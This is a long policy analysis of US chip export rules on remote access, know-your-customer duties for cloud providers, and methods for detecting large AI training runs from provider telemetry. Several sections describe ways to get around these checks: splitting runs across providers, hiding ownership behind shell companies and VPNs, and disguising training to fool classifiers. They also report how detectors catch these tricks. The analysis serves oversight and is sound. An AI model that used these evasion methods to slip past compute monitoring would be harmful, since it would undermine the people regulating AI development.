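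Compute is "significant" when the combined total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips involved is above 12,000,000. Morrison Foerster says this limit applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers," which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Big cloud providers connect their sites in roughly this way, so they may have to add up Chinese customers' use across many buildings. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the compute that serves Chinese customers separate from the rest.

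Operators also need to know whether to add together the compute they provide to different customers. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity," whereas Morrison Foerster describes a threshold for compute provided to "companies." A cautious operator would count the total. For example, ten unrelated Chinese firms that each rent 100 H100 chips at one site would each be far below the limit, but together they would exceed it.

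The rule can apply to chips already in service. If a Japanese data center bought chips for local customers in 2025 and gives a Chinese developer access above the threshold in 2027, the change of use requires a license, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. US export law usually exempts foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but that exemption isn't available here, so chips built into a foreign server are still controlled.

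The rule appears to leave out data centers in the United States, despite the phrase "wherever located" in BIS's description. It applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and renting a chip in Virginia to a Chinese company involves none of these. The Remote Access Security Act would address that case by letting BIS regulate the access itself.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems because it considers them less of a security threat. Large Chinese shopping and video companies can therefore keep running their recommenders on rented chips abroad. But the same chips can train a language model overnight, and some newer recommenders use designs borrowed from language models. A provider can look up a customer's headquarters before signing, but to rely on the exemption it has to be confident about the customer's workload throughout the contract.

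Data centers that were already above the threshold when the rule appeared must have a license by February 17, 2027, if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough. The agencies' review alone can take 90 days, so a data center that applied on the first day could still miss the deadline. BIS will review applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial, and could attach conditions to the licenses it grants.

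### Licenses for Southeast Asia and Brazil

The second part of the rule now requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The United Arab Emirates is not among the five because it is in Country Group D:4, which was already subject to a license requirement.

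Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need this license if the exporter reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). This exclusion doesn't apply to § 744.24, which also covers American cloud providers' foreign sites. The examples below assume that the data center has no other customers from Group D:5 or Macau.

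| Transaction | License for the five countries? | License under § 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| A US cloud provider ships 2,000 H100s to its own site in Malaysia to serve local banks | No, if the exporter files reports | No |
| A Malaysian cloud provider buys the same chips for the same banks | Yes | No |
| The US provider later rents 1,000 of those chips to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing AI developer | No, while the provider keeps the chips | Yes, as a change of use |
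| A data center in France rents 1,000 H100s to that subsidiary | No | Yes |
| The French data center rents it only 500 H100s | No | No, unless linked sites push the total over the limit |
| The French data center rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese retailer for product recommendations | No | No |

The second row matters most for infrastructure conditions. Before November, an exporter could generally send chips to a Malaysian company without a license if the company had no Chinese parent and the exporter knew of no prohibited use, so BIS had no license to attach conditions to. BIS can now ask such a buyer for inspections, stronger security or even model testing as a condition of approval.

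The exclusion for American companies gives up the chance to set conditions on the buyers most likely to build the biggest sites. Microsoft or Google can expand in Malaysia by having its suppliers report the shipments, so BIS can see how many chips arrive but can't set terms through this license. A model trained in an American company's data center can be just as dangerous or as badly guarded as one trained elsewhere. So even if the government reasonably thinks American companies are less likely to pass chips on to China, that is a weaker reason to exempt their tenants from security or testing duties.

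The Commerce Department also intends to pressure governments. It will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and says it may restrict imports from them or downgrade their status under US export controls. A country that earns much of its income from exports to the United States would have a strong reason to police its data centers.

### What a customer can train below the threshold

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its data sheet also gives a figure twice as high, which relies on skipping some of the zeros in a calculation, but TPP ignores that shortcut. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, and the threshold therefore allows roughly 760 chips:

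12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100 chips

At 16 bits, those chips have a combined peak of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At a realistic 40% of that peak, over 100 days, the total is:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The table shows how long the same chips would need to match the training compute of some well-known models. OpenAI and Meta published the totals for GPT-3 and Llama 3.1. The figure for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, is calculated from its published size and amount of training data, and the figure for xAI's Grok 4 is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

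| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Time at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 12 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 years |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | more than 50 years |

The threshold therefore blocks frontier-scale training at any one data center. The 100-day total is about half a percent of the compute used to train Grok 4, and leading developers have probably used even more on their newest models, though they rarely publish the amounts. But DeepSeek-V3 was one of the strongest openly available models at its release, and a Chinese company could train a model on that scale abroad within half a year without a license. The run would be shorter if the company did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did.

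The threshold limits how many chips a customer can use at once but not for how long. Renting 700 H100s for a year stays below the limit and provides about 8.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% of peak. Renting 800 for one day exceeds the limit but provides less than 1/300 as much computation. A limit on total chip-hours would track training more closely, though providers would have to add up each customer's use over time.

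A customer could also split its use among unconnected providers. Ten contracts for 700 chips each would give it 7,000. Training one model across all of them would be slow and awkward, because the chips need to exchange results constantly. Running ten separate experiments, or using finished models to produce training data, would be much easier.

The threshold becomes more permissive as developers learn to do more with the same compute. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that pace held for two years, 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2028 could train a model that would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, close to common estimates of GPT-4's training compute. Faster chips don't weaken the threshold by themselves, since the limit allows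 only about 330 B200s.

Customers can also start from someone else's published model and use their compute to improve it. BIS could lower the threshold every year or two to compensate, but halving it, to about 380 H100s, would cover more companies that run ordinary business software or serve finished models.

### The government's case and the objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls." If a Chinese company needs a license to own a cluster in Malaysia, it makes little sense to let it rent the same cluster freely. BIS warns that access to so much compute could support weapons development, cyberattacks, disinformation and the theft of algorithms. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*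 (2026) as an important step that closes gaps China had exploited for years.

The argument for consistency is strong, but it also draws attention to the government's other decisions. BIS has approved 150,000 chips for Tencent to install in China, while a foreign data center needs a license to rent Tencent 800 H100s. Both require case-by-case approval, so the law isn't contradictory. But if the government is mainly worried about what Chinese companies might train, it has more reason to limit the 150,000 chips than the 800.

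Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that the compute installed in the United States in 2027 would be 12 times the total available to Chinese companies, instead of six times, if Washington enforced its limits on remote access, stopped chip smuggling and withdrew the H200 licenses. The estimate combines all three measures, so it doesn't show how much the remote access rule would contribute alone.

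Rhodium projects that with strict controls, the American lead in 2030 would be 17 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly and five times if it grows quickly. In a looser scenario, in which Chinese companies rent American compute through the big US cloud providers, the lead would be five times with slow growth and three times with quick growth. The controls therefore make much less difference if Chinese chip production grows quickly.

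This uncertainty is central to the industry's main objection. Before the rule came out, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that tighter controls would push China toward self-reliance and that selling abroad would help American companies compete with Chinese rivals. A Chinese developer that loses access to rented chips in Malaysia may buy from Huawei instead. But China's government already wants its companies to switch to domestic chips, regardless of US policy. If Chinese factories can't meet the demand, the controls will leave Chinese developers with less compute in the meantime.

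Lawyers have objected more to how the rule works. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as issues for companies to raise in public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. The firm also calls "contestable" several of BIS's assertions about the legal status of data centers that were already serving Chinese companies. If BIS believes that some operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions were already breaking the law, an operator that applies for a license to continue may be giving the agency evidence to use against it.

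The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may also be reluctant to enforce the rule. BIS usually drafts chip rules itself and then consults other agencies, but it announced that officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work on this one and drafted the text. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that unprecedented and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end," according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). If McGuire is right, BIS will be deciding on applications and investigating violations under a rule it didn't want.

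### Customers that don't need a license

Section 744.24 sets no duties for customers from other countries. A French AI company could rent 100,000 H100s from an American provider in Malaysia and train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Neither company would need a license under the rule, and it wouldn't require anyone to protect the weights, test the model or tell BIS about the run. A provider would still need a license to rent 800 chips to a Chinese developer, even if the developer had excellent security and independent testing.

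That follows from the rule's purpose, which is to limit Chinese access to compute, but BIS could use the same legal form for a training condition. The control on changes of use already allows it to impose a duty on chips that were installed years ago, whoever owns them now. A future rule could replace the headquarters test with a test of the customer's safeguards. Hypothetical wording might be:

> A license is required to export, reexport or transfer covered chips with knowledge that a data center will provide more than 460,000,000 aggregate TPP to any company that does not hold a current security and testing certificate from an assessor approved by BIS.

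This higher threshold equals about 29,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 40% of peak performance. Most ordinary customers would fall below it. The assessor would do the technical work, so a provider could check a certificate about as easily as a headquarters address, without inspecting the customer's code.

Like § 744.24, such a rule would still miss developers that train in the United States.

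## Know-your-customer duties for cloud providers

To apply the November 2026 rule, a data center has to know where its customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. It must ask the customer, check the answer and notice if the ownership changes. Banks already do this under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, and since 2021 the US government has considered similar rules for cloud providers.

### How banks identify their customers

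When a company opens an account, a US bank collects its name, address and tax number and checks them against documents or databases. The bank then identifies the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. A 2016 Treasury rule defines them as anyone who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one person who runs it.

Next, the bank judges how risky the account is. A dentist's practice gets less scrutiny than a week-old trading company that expects large transfers from abroad. The bank keeps the customer's identity records for five years after the account closes. It must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury without telling the customer, and it should refuse an account if it can't establish who the customer is.

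A bank can see the amount, sender and recipient of each payment, which is most of what an investigator needs to spot money laundering. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but that reveals much less about what the customer is doing.

### From Executive Order 13984 to the 2024 proposed rule

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, directing the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. The order was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved on before investigators could trace them, and it didn't mention AI training.

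In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), directed Commerce to propose that cloud providers also report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce wrote its own technical test, a training run would count only if it exceeded both of the order's main thresholds, 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute and a cluster capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second.

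The cluster threshold equals about 100,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision. A data center with 30,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could therefore have finished a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a little over three months without meeting the definition.

Commerce combined the two orders in a draft regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have collected:

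- the customer's name and address, and the places from which it would use the service
- the names of its beneficial owners, defined as people with at least 25% of the company or substantial control over it
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses used to reach the account, with the time of each access.

The draft left out national identification numbers because Commerce concluded that checking them would be unduly burdensome. Each provider could choose its own verification methods, as long as they gave it a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. It would have to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* compares these identification programs to banks' anti-money-laundering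 programs.

The identity checks applied no matter how little computing a customer used, and they covered free trials and some services that only route internet traffic. A student in Toronto trying out one small server would have gone through the same basic process as a company renting 10,000 chips.

Only the training reports were limited to large models. A provider would have had 15 days to report a covered run, giving the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of AI chip. The provider would also have had to describe how the customer protected its model weights and list any serious security breaches in the previous four years. The draft didn't require safety test results, though Commerce could have requested more information about national security risks.

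### Foreign resellers and exemptions

The draft treated an American reseller as a provider with the same duties. Commerce planned to reach foreign resellers through their suppliers, in effect requiring a flow-down clause. A US provider could have done business only with foreign resellers whose identification programs met the same standards. A provider that learned a reseller had not fixed a failing program would have had 30 days to end the relationship. Resellers would also have reported training runs to the provider, which would have passed the reports on to Commerce.

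Under the draft, a US cloud company's foreign subsidiary did not count as a US provider. It might have counted as a foreign reseller if it sold its parent's capacity, but the draft was unclear on whether a subsidiary that owned its data center would also count.

A provider could have avoided the identity checks by convincing Commerce that it had a strong program for detecting and stopping abuse. Commerce would have considered whether the provider helped law enforcement and shared threat information with other companies. This exemption did not cover training reports, so an exempt provider would still have had to report a large foreign training run. The rule also excluded accounts if the customer and all its beneficial owners were American, so such a customer could have trained a model of any size without its cloud provider reporting anything.

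### What became of the rule

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 but left his own 2021 order, Executive Order 13984, in place. A March notice in the Federal Register (2026) still lists the 2021 order among the measures taken under the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version since. As of December 2026, US cloud providers therefore have no general duty to verify foreign customers or report their training runs. Commerce could still finish the identity rule under the 2021 order, but the sections on training reports and foreign resellers relied on the order that Trump revoked and would need a new legal basis.

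### Schemes limited to large customers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a narrower system in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), published shortly before Executive Order 14110. Providers would investigate only customers whose compute use passed a threshold. The government would set the threshold high enough to cover only frontier developers and adjust it as the technology changed. Providers would also keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would need its own specialists to design the scheme with the industry and enforce it, and would try to persuade other countries to adopt compatible rules.

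Egan and Heim saw an advantage in regulating chip rentals over sales. A provider can suspend a customer's access at any time, even in the middle of a training run. It can also limit how much compute a customer gets, whereas a sale is all or nothing. Regulators therefore keep the leverage they would lose once a chip was delivered, as long as the provider is willing to obey them.

California's legislature wrote a similar idea into SB 1047, a 2024 bill on AI safety. It applied to anyone operating a cluster with a peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. When a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, which generally meant more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million, the operator had to do several things:

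- record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- repeat the checks before each further use on that scale
- keep records for seven years and show them to the state attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly all the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

Unlike the federal draft, SB 1047 would have covered American customers too. Providers would also have had to ask about customers' intent as well as their identity, although a customer could lie. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models. SB 53, which he signed a year later, regulates developers and places no equivalent duties on cloud providers.

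### Rules since 2025 and in other countries

Since 2025, the US government has placed know-your-customer requirements mostly in export controls aimed at China, including the screening terms for H200-class chips and the November rule's ultimate-parent test. BIS also advised exporters in May 2025 to check when a new customer was founded and where its parent was based.

India has one of the broadest identity rules for cloud companies. Since 2022, its cybersecurity agency has required data centers, cloud providers and virtual private network (VPN) services to record customers' validated names and addresses, ownership and purpose for hiring the service. Providers must keep this information for at least five years after the customer leaves. China's Cybersecurity Law, amended in 2025, requires users to provide their real identities for network access and several other services. Neither country designed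 these rules to find large training runs.

The European Union relies more on information that companies already have. Its e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 2026, lets authorities in one member state order a cloud company in another to hand over data about a user, but it does not require the company to verify that the user's name is real. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of large models but does not give cloud providers a general duty to identify those developers.

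### A new company asks for 4,000 chips

Suppose Larkfield AI, an invented company registered in Singapore ten weeks ago, asks to rent 4,000 H100s in Japan from an American cloud provider for six months. At $2 per chip-hour, the contract is worth about $35 million. Larkfield's founder, who lives in Singapore, owns 60% of the company through a holding company. A second holding company, registered in the British Virgin Islands, owns the other 40%.

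| Step | What a diligent provider would learn | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | The company is real but new, with one director and no products | Someone else gives the director instructions |
| Find the owners | An investor in Shenzhen owns 60% of the second holding company | The founder holds some shares for another person under a private agreement |
| Assess the risk | A fourth company paid the deposit | Where that company got the money |
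| Keep records | Some engineers log in from Shenzhen | Others use a VPN that makes them appear to be in Singapore |
| Report or refuse | Larkfield's ownership and funding need an explanation | A rejected Larkfield opens an account elsewhere under a new name |

The size of the investor's stake depends on how the provider calculates it. Multiplying the investor's 60% of the holding company by the holding company's 40% of Larkfield gives 24%, just under the usual threshold for a beneficial owner, so a careless provider might never ask for the investor's name. But a majority owner of the holding company can normally decide how it votes all of its Larkfield shares, so a careful provider would treat the investor as controlling 40%.

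That still doesn't make Larkfield Chinese under the ultimate-parent test. The founder's holding company owns the majority and is in Singapore, so on paper the provider needs no license. If the investor actually controls Larkfield, the provider might need one, and 4,000 chips is more than five times the limit for a Chinese company. The provider should ask who can appoint directors, whose money paid the deposit, and who will receive the finished model. If the answers don't make sense, it can refuse, or start with a few hundred chips while it investigates.

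The 2024 draft would have required much less. The provider could have opened the account once it had a reasonable belief about the identities of Larkfield and its owners. At 40% of peak speed, 4,000 H100s would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in six months, a quarter of the interim threshold for a training report. Commerce could have ordered providers to restrict a foreign customer that had a record of cyberattacks, but the draft gave them 180 days to act, and by then Larkfield's contract would have been almost over.

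### Cost, privacy and lost business

Commerce estimated that the whole draft would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because Commerce didn't know how many companies resold cloud services. For identity checks, it assumed 20 companies each opening 100 foreign accounts a year in the low estimate, and 1,837 companies each opening 1,000 in the high one. Each check takes 20 minutes and costs about $39. A large provider could open far more than 1,000 accounts a year. Checking a million foreign customers at the same rate would cost it $39 million, although software would probably do much of the work for less.

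A threshold avoids most of this expense. If the provider spent $50,000 on lawyers and investigators to examine Larkfield, that would add about 0.14% to the cost of the contract. A provider would want to do some of this checking anyway, since it could lose millions if a customer that size failed to pay.

Privacy is a stronger objection to checking everyone. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told Commerce that the draft would harm users who value the privacy and security of their personal and commercial information, and would ultimately harm US national security. Stored identity documents attract thieves. In 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed images of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The draft required providers to limit access to the records, but providers could protect customers better by not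 collecting documents from people who rent one small server. A company that wants thousands of chips has less claim to anonymity, and most of what it would disclose is about the business rather than private individuals.

Foreign customers might also switch to providers outside the United States, as some companies warned in their 2021 comments on Commerce's plans. India's experience partly supports that warning. ExpressVPN, NordVPN and Surfshark all removed their servers from the country in 2022 to avoid keeping the records its rule required. A hacker who needs an ordinary server can choose from hundreds of companies, but far fewer can supply thousands of advanced chips. Section 744.24 already requires foreign-owned data centers with American chips to investigate who their customers are. Applying the same threshold to those data centers would give large customers less reason to move.

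### How well identity checks catch shell companies

Determined customers can hide their identity behind a shell company. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the government's aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but expected the proposed measures to be ineffective. Some commenters had similarly argued in 2021 that capable attackers know how to get past an identity check.

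An experiment with firms that set up companies for clients suggests that this worry is justified. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants seeking an anonymous company and sent about 7,400 emails to such firms in 182 countries. Of the replies, 48% failed to ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents at all, although international standards already called for these checks. A cloud provider that asks for Larkfield's registration papers is partly relying on firms like these to have carried out those checks.

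In March 2025 the US Treasury also exempted companies formed in the country from reporting their owners to a federal register. The change should make it harder for law enforcement to find people hiding behind shell companies, according to NOTUS's *How Trump Came to Gut a Once-Popular Tool to Track Financial Crimes*. Cloud providers had no general access to the register, so the exemption did not weaken their own checks. But investigators who receive a suspicious name from a provider now have fewer places to look it up.

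KYC checks can be useful even when they fail to stop a customer from signing up under a false identity. Creating that identity takes time and money, and the customer has to keep it up through months of payments, log-ins and calls to technical support, which leave records that can help investigators later. The checks also work better on large orders than on small ones, because a shell company can easily produce a registration certificate but will find it harder to explain where it got $35 million.

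### Why identity says little about safety

A cloud provider would learn from an identity check who owns an AI developer, where it is based and which bank it uses, but not whether it has tested its model for dangerous capabilities or left the weights where any employee could copy them. A famous developer would pass within minutes even if its safeguards were poor, and Larkfield might fail even if its safeguards were excellent.

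Identifying customers helps less with AI risk than it does with money laundering at banks. Laundering depends largely on whose money it is and where it came from, so knowing the people involved helps an investigator a great deal. The risk from a model depends much more on how the developer trains, tests and guards it. Executive Order 14110 reflected this difference by relying on cloud providers to report foreign training runs but requiring developers themselves to report the results of safety tests.

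The 2024 draft would have required cloud providers to report on one safety practice, the protection of model weights. The provider would have had to certify that its report was "true, correct, and complete," although it would usually have learned about the customer's security from the customer. Some providers might have demanded an outside audit before signing, but less cautious ones would have copied the customer's answers into the form.

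An agency still needs to know who a cloud provider's customers are to enforce a training condition. It can't send a testing order to a company it can't find, or fine an owner whose name it doesn't know. It also needs reliable names to detect a developer that splits a training run among several providers, because it can add up the compute only if every provider reports the same owner.

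## What a cloud provider can check about a tenant's training

Once a cloud provider knows who its customer is, an agency might also ask what the customer is doing with the chips. The provider can judge the scale of the work fairly well from its own meters, but it can learn little from them about how the customer tests its model or protects the weights.

### What a provider sees and doesn't see

Heim and colleagues surveyed the evidence that providers hold, drawing on company privacy policies and six interviews with providers. The table below starts with the evidence furthest from the customer's code.

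| Evidence | Does the provider normally have it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Account details, payments, log-in addresses | Yes | Who is renting, if the details are true |
| Chips reserved and hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computation the customer could have done |
| Power use, traffic between machines and to the internet | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the machines are busy and working together |
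| Load on each chip's processor and memory | Some providers do | How much work the chips actually did |
| Code, training data, model weights, test results | No | What the model learned and how the customer tested it |

The provider counts the chips a customer reserves, and the customer can hardly change that count, though it can lie about its address. Providers need the count for their bills, so a regulator could ask for it without making them install anything new.

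Under their terms of service, cloud providers open a customer's files only with permission, when the law requires it, or to keep the machines working. AI developers have good reason to insist on this limit, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out chips and also build their own models. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn about a training run without reading its files.

### Estimating total compute

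The simplest method multiplies four numbers:

total compute = chips × peak rate × utilization × seconds

The first and last come from the bill, and the peak rate comes from the chip's data sheet. Utilization is the share of the peak that the chips achieve in practice. For a tenant that trains on 40,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilization, the sum is:

40,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

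That is above the usual reporting threshold of 10²⁶. But the provider has to estimate the utilization, and at 30% the same rental comes to only 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the tenant would not have to report. Meta achieved between 38% and 43% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model, so 40% is a reasonable guess for a well-run job, but a less experienced developer might get much less. The peak rate is uncertain too, because the bill doesn't show whether the tenant used 16-bit numbers or the faster 8-bit ones.

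Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ operations would require around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilization. With the 16-bit peak rate above, the same calculation gives only about 38,000. A rule that relies on this calculation should therefore state which peak rate and utilization to assume, or two providers with identical customers could reach opposite conclusions.

Providers can measure utilization instead of assuming it. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they have executed, and memory traffic gives another estimate. Power use is a cruder guide because it doesn't rise linearly with the work done.

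Either way, the result is only an upper limit on the compute used in any one training run, because the tenant may have trained ten small models instead of one large one, or spent half the time answering customers' questions. The provider can still use this limit to rule customers out. Someone who rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days can't reach 10²⁶ FLOP, even running them at full speed with 8-bit numbers.

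### A training run split between two providers

If the same tenant splits a training run between two providers and rents 20,000 chips from each, each provider will correctly calculate about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the reporting threshold. The full run is above the threshold, but neither provider reports it.

An agency could catch this case by asking providers to report capacity instead of estimated use. At full 16-bit speed, 20,000 H100s could perform 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, so both providers would report the tenant. They would also report many customers who never came near the threshold, and a run split among more companies could still go unnoticed. Having someone add up each provider's share of the run would be more reliable.

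Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, work out what that would require. "Compute structuring" is their term for dividing or altering a job to avoid regulation, by analogy with bank customers who break up large deposits. Each provider would send a central body a record of every sizable job, containing:

- an identifier for the customer, which has to be the same at every provider
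- the start and end dates
- the total compute and the rate at which the customer used it
- the speed of the connections between machines
- the amount of data the job exchanged with other clusters.

The central body would group the records by customer and add up the compute used by jobs that ran one after another. It would also include jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged enough data to be parts of one run. A total above the threshold would lead to an inspection but wouldn't prove a violation, because a company can legitimately train two unrelated models using 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each.

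The amount of data the clusters exchange helps to tell these cases apart. Clusters that train one model together have to keep combining their updates, each of which can be about as large as the model. A model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. *INTELLECT-1*, a much smaller model that its developers trained over the internet, combined updates once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). At that pace, a cluster training the larger model would send out nearly 7 petabytes in 90 days, before any compression. Providers commonly meter traffic leaving their data centers, so they would have a record of it. Two unrelated projects would have little reason to exchange so much data.

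Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if developers learned to train frontier models in parts that hardly communicate. Nobody has shown that this can be done, but training methods are moving in that direction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents and warns that large training runs could become much harder to detect physically within a decade.

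The scheme also has to collect records on customers well below the reporting threshold, since small jobs may add up to a large one. For a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, Seferis and Fist suggest recording jobs from 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% utilization, about 325 H100s reach that in 90 days, at a cost of roughly $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. Plenty of companies with no interest in frontier models spend that much. The records could use code numbers instead of names, but a rival would still learn a lot from a list of who is training what size of model and when. Because cloud providers compete with one another, that is a good reason to have them send the records to a government agency rather than exchange them directly.

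US law would probably allow such reports more readily than access to files. Under the third-party doctrine, people have weaker constitutional protection for information they have handed to a company. *Compute Monitoring*, a Harvard law journal article, argues that the doctrine may limit privacy protection for usage figures but not for encrypted content. It also argues that routine reporting of compute data would likely survive a free-speech challenge, but that a duty would be at greater risk if it were burdensome or required subjective judgments from providers. An agency would be safer asking a provider for a count of chip-hours than for its opinion of whether a customer's project looks dangerous.

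### Telling training from other work

A tenant's total compute use doesn't show what the compute was for. A large company might rent 40,000 chips to run a finished chatbot, which wouldn't count toward a training threshold. Researchers distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) by the different physical traces they leave.

Inference passes data forward through the model once. Training adds a backward pass to calculate how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the weights. Large training runs also keep thousands of chips steadily busy, whereas a chatbot's load rises and falls with its users. The chips in a training run exchange regular bursts of traffic with each other and have little contact with the internet.

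When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, the best classifiers were about 95% accurate at recognizing types of AI workload, mostly in small, tidy experiments. They warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) have since achieved higher accuracy in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Once per second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Their 1,404 runs on nine types of chip covered training, inference and unrelated work such as rendering video and mining cryptocurrency. They then trained a classifier to label 30-second stretches as training or not. It labeled 98.2% of stretches correctly and mistook 3.1% of the non-training stretches for training.

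A 3% false alarm rate becomes a problem when training runs are rare. If a provider has 1,000 large jobs and 20 of them are training, the classifier would catch nearly all 20 but also wrongly flag about 30 others, so most of the flagged customers would have done nothing reportable. The provider could reduce these errors by examining only customers with enough chips to cross the threshold and watching each job for days instead of half a minute. It could also ask customers what they are running, as Heim and colleagues suggest, and investigate only when the answer doesn't match the readings.

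Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool their own classifier. Over five rounds, they disguised training in 20 broad ways and retrained the classifier after each round. When they held back one disguise at a time and tested the classifier on it, the classifier still averaged above 90%. Its weakest results, between 43% and 87%, came when the person hiding the run had studied its inner workings. Disguised training was easier to catch on several chips than on one. This is encouraging for regulators, but the experiments used at most eight chips at once, and nobody has published a comparable test on a frontier cluster.

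Modern training also includes a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Much of the computing in that stage goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. A classifier that labels this inference as ordinary use of a finished model could badly underestimate the computing used in a training run. A regulator would have to decide whether this inference counts as training and test the classifier on runs that include reinforcement learning.

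All of this assumes the readings are genuine. A tenant that controls only its own programs can't easily alter the readings, but large AI customers often rent whole machines and install their own system software. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the chip itself would have to protect and sign the readings to guard against a tenant with that much control.

An inspector could instead bring a separate meter. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded its electricity use ten million times per second. Using five seconds of data, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. After some retraining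 and an extra rule for the disguise that was hardest to detect, the classifier caught at least 98% of the disguised runs.

The probe doesn't depend on the operator's software, but somebody has to install it and make sure nobody interferes with it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this would probably require continuous on-site monitoring. Inspectors wouldn't need a probe on every chip. If they placed 50 at random in a data center and a hidden run used a tenth of the chips, the chance that every probe would miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That calculation holds only if inspectors move the probes without notice. The experiment covered a single chip, so it is unclear how well the method works on other chip models or in a crowded server.

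*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) addresses the case where neither the machine nor the chip can be trusted. Its method gives the chip predetermined computations and measures the delays, which lengthen when other work is competing for the hardware. This can reveal that a supposedly idle chip is busy. A regulator would want to know more than that, but the result is harder to fake than a reading supplied by the chip's owner.

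### Independent audits

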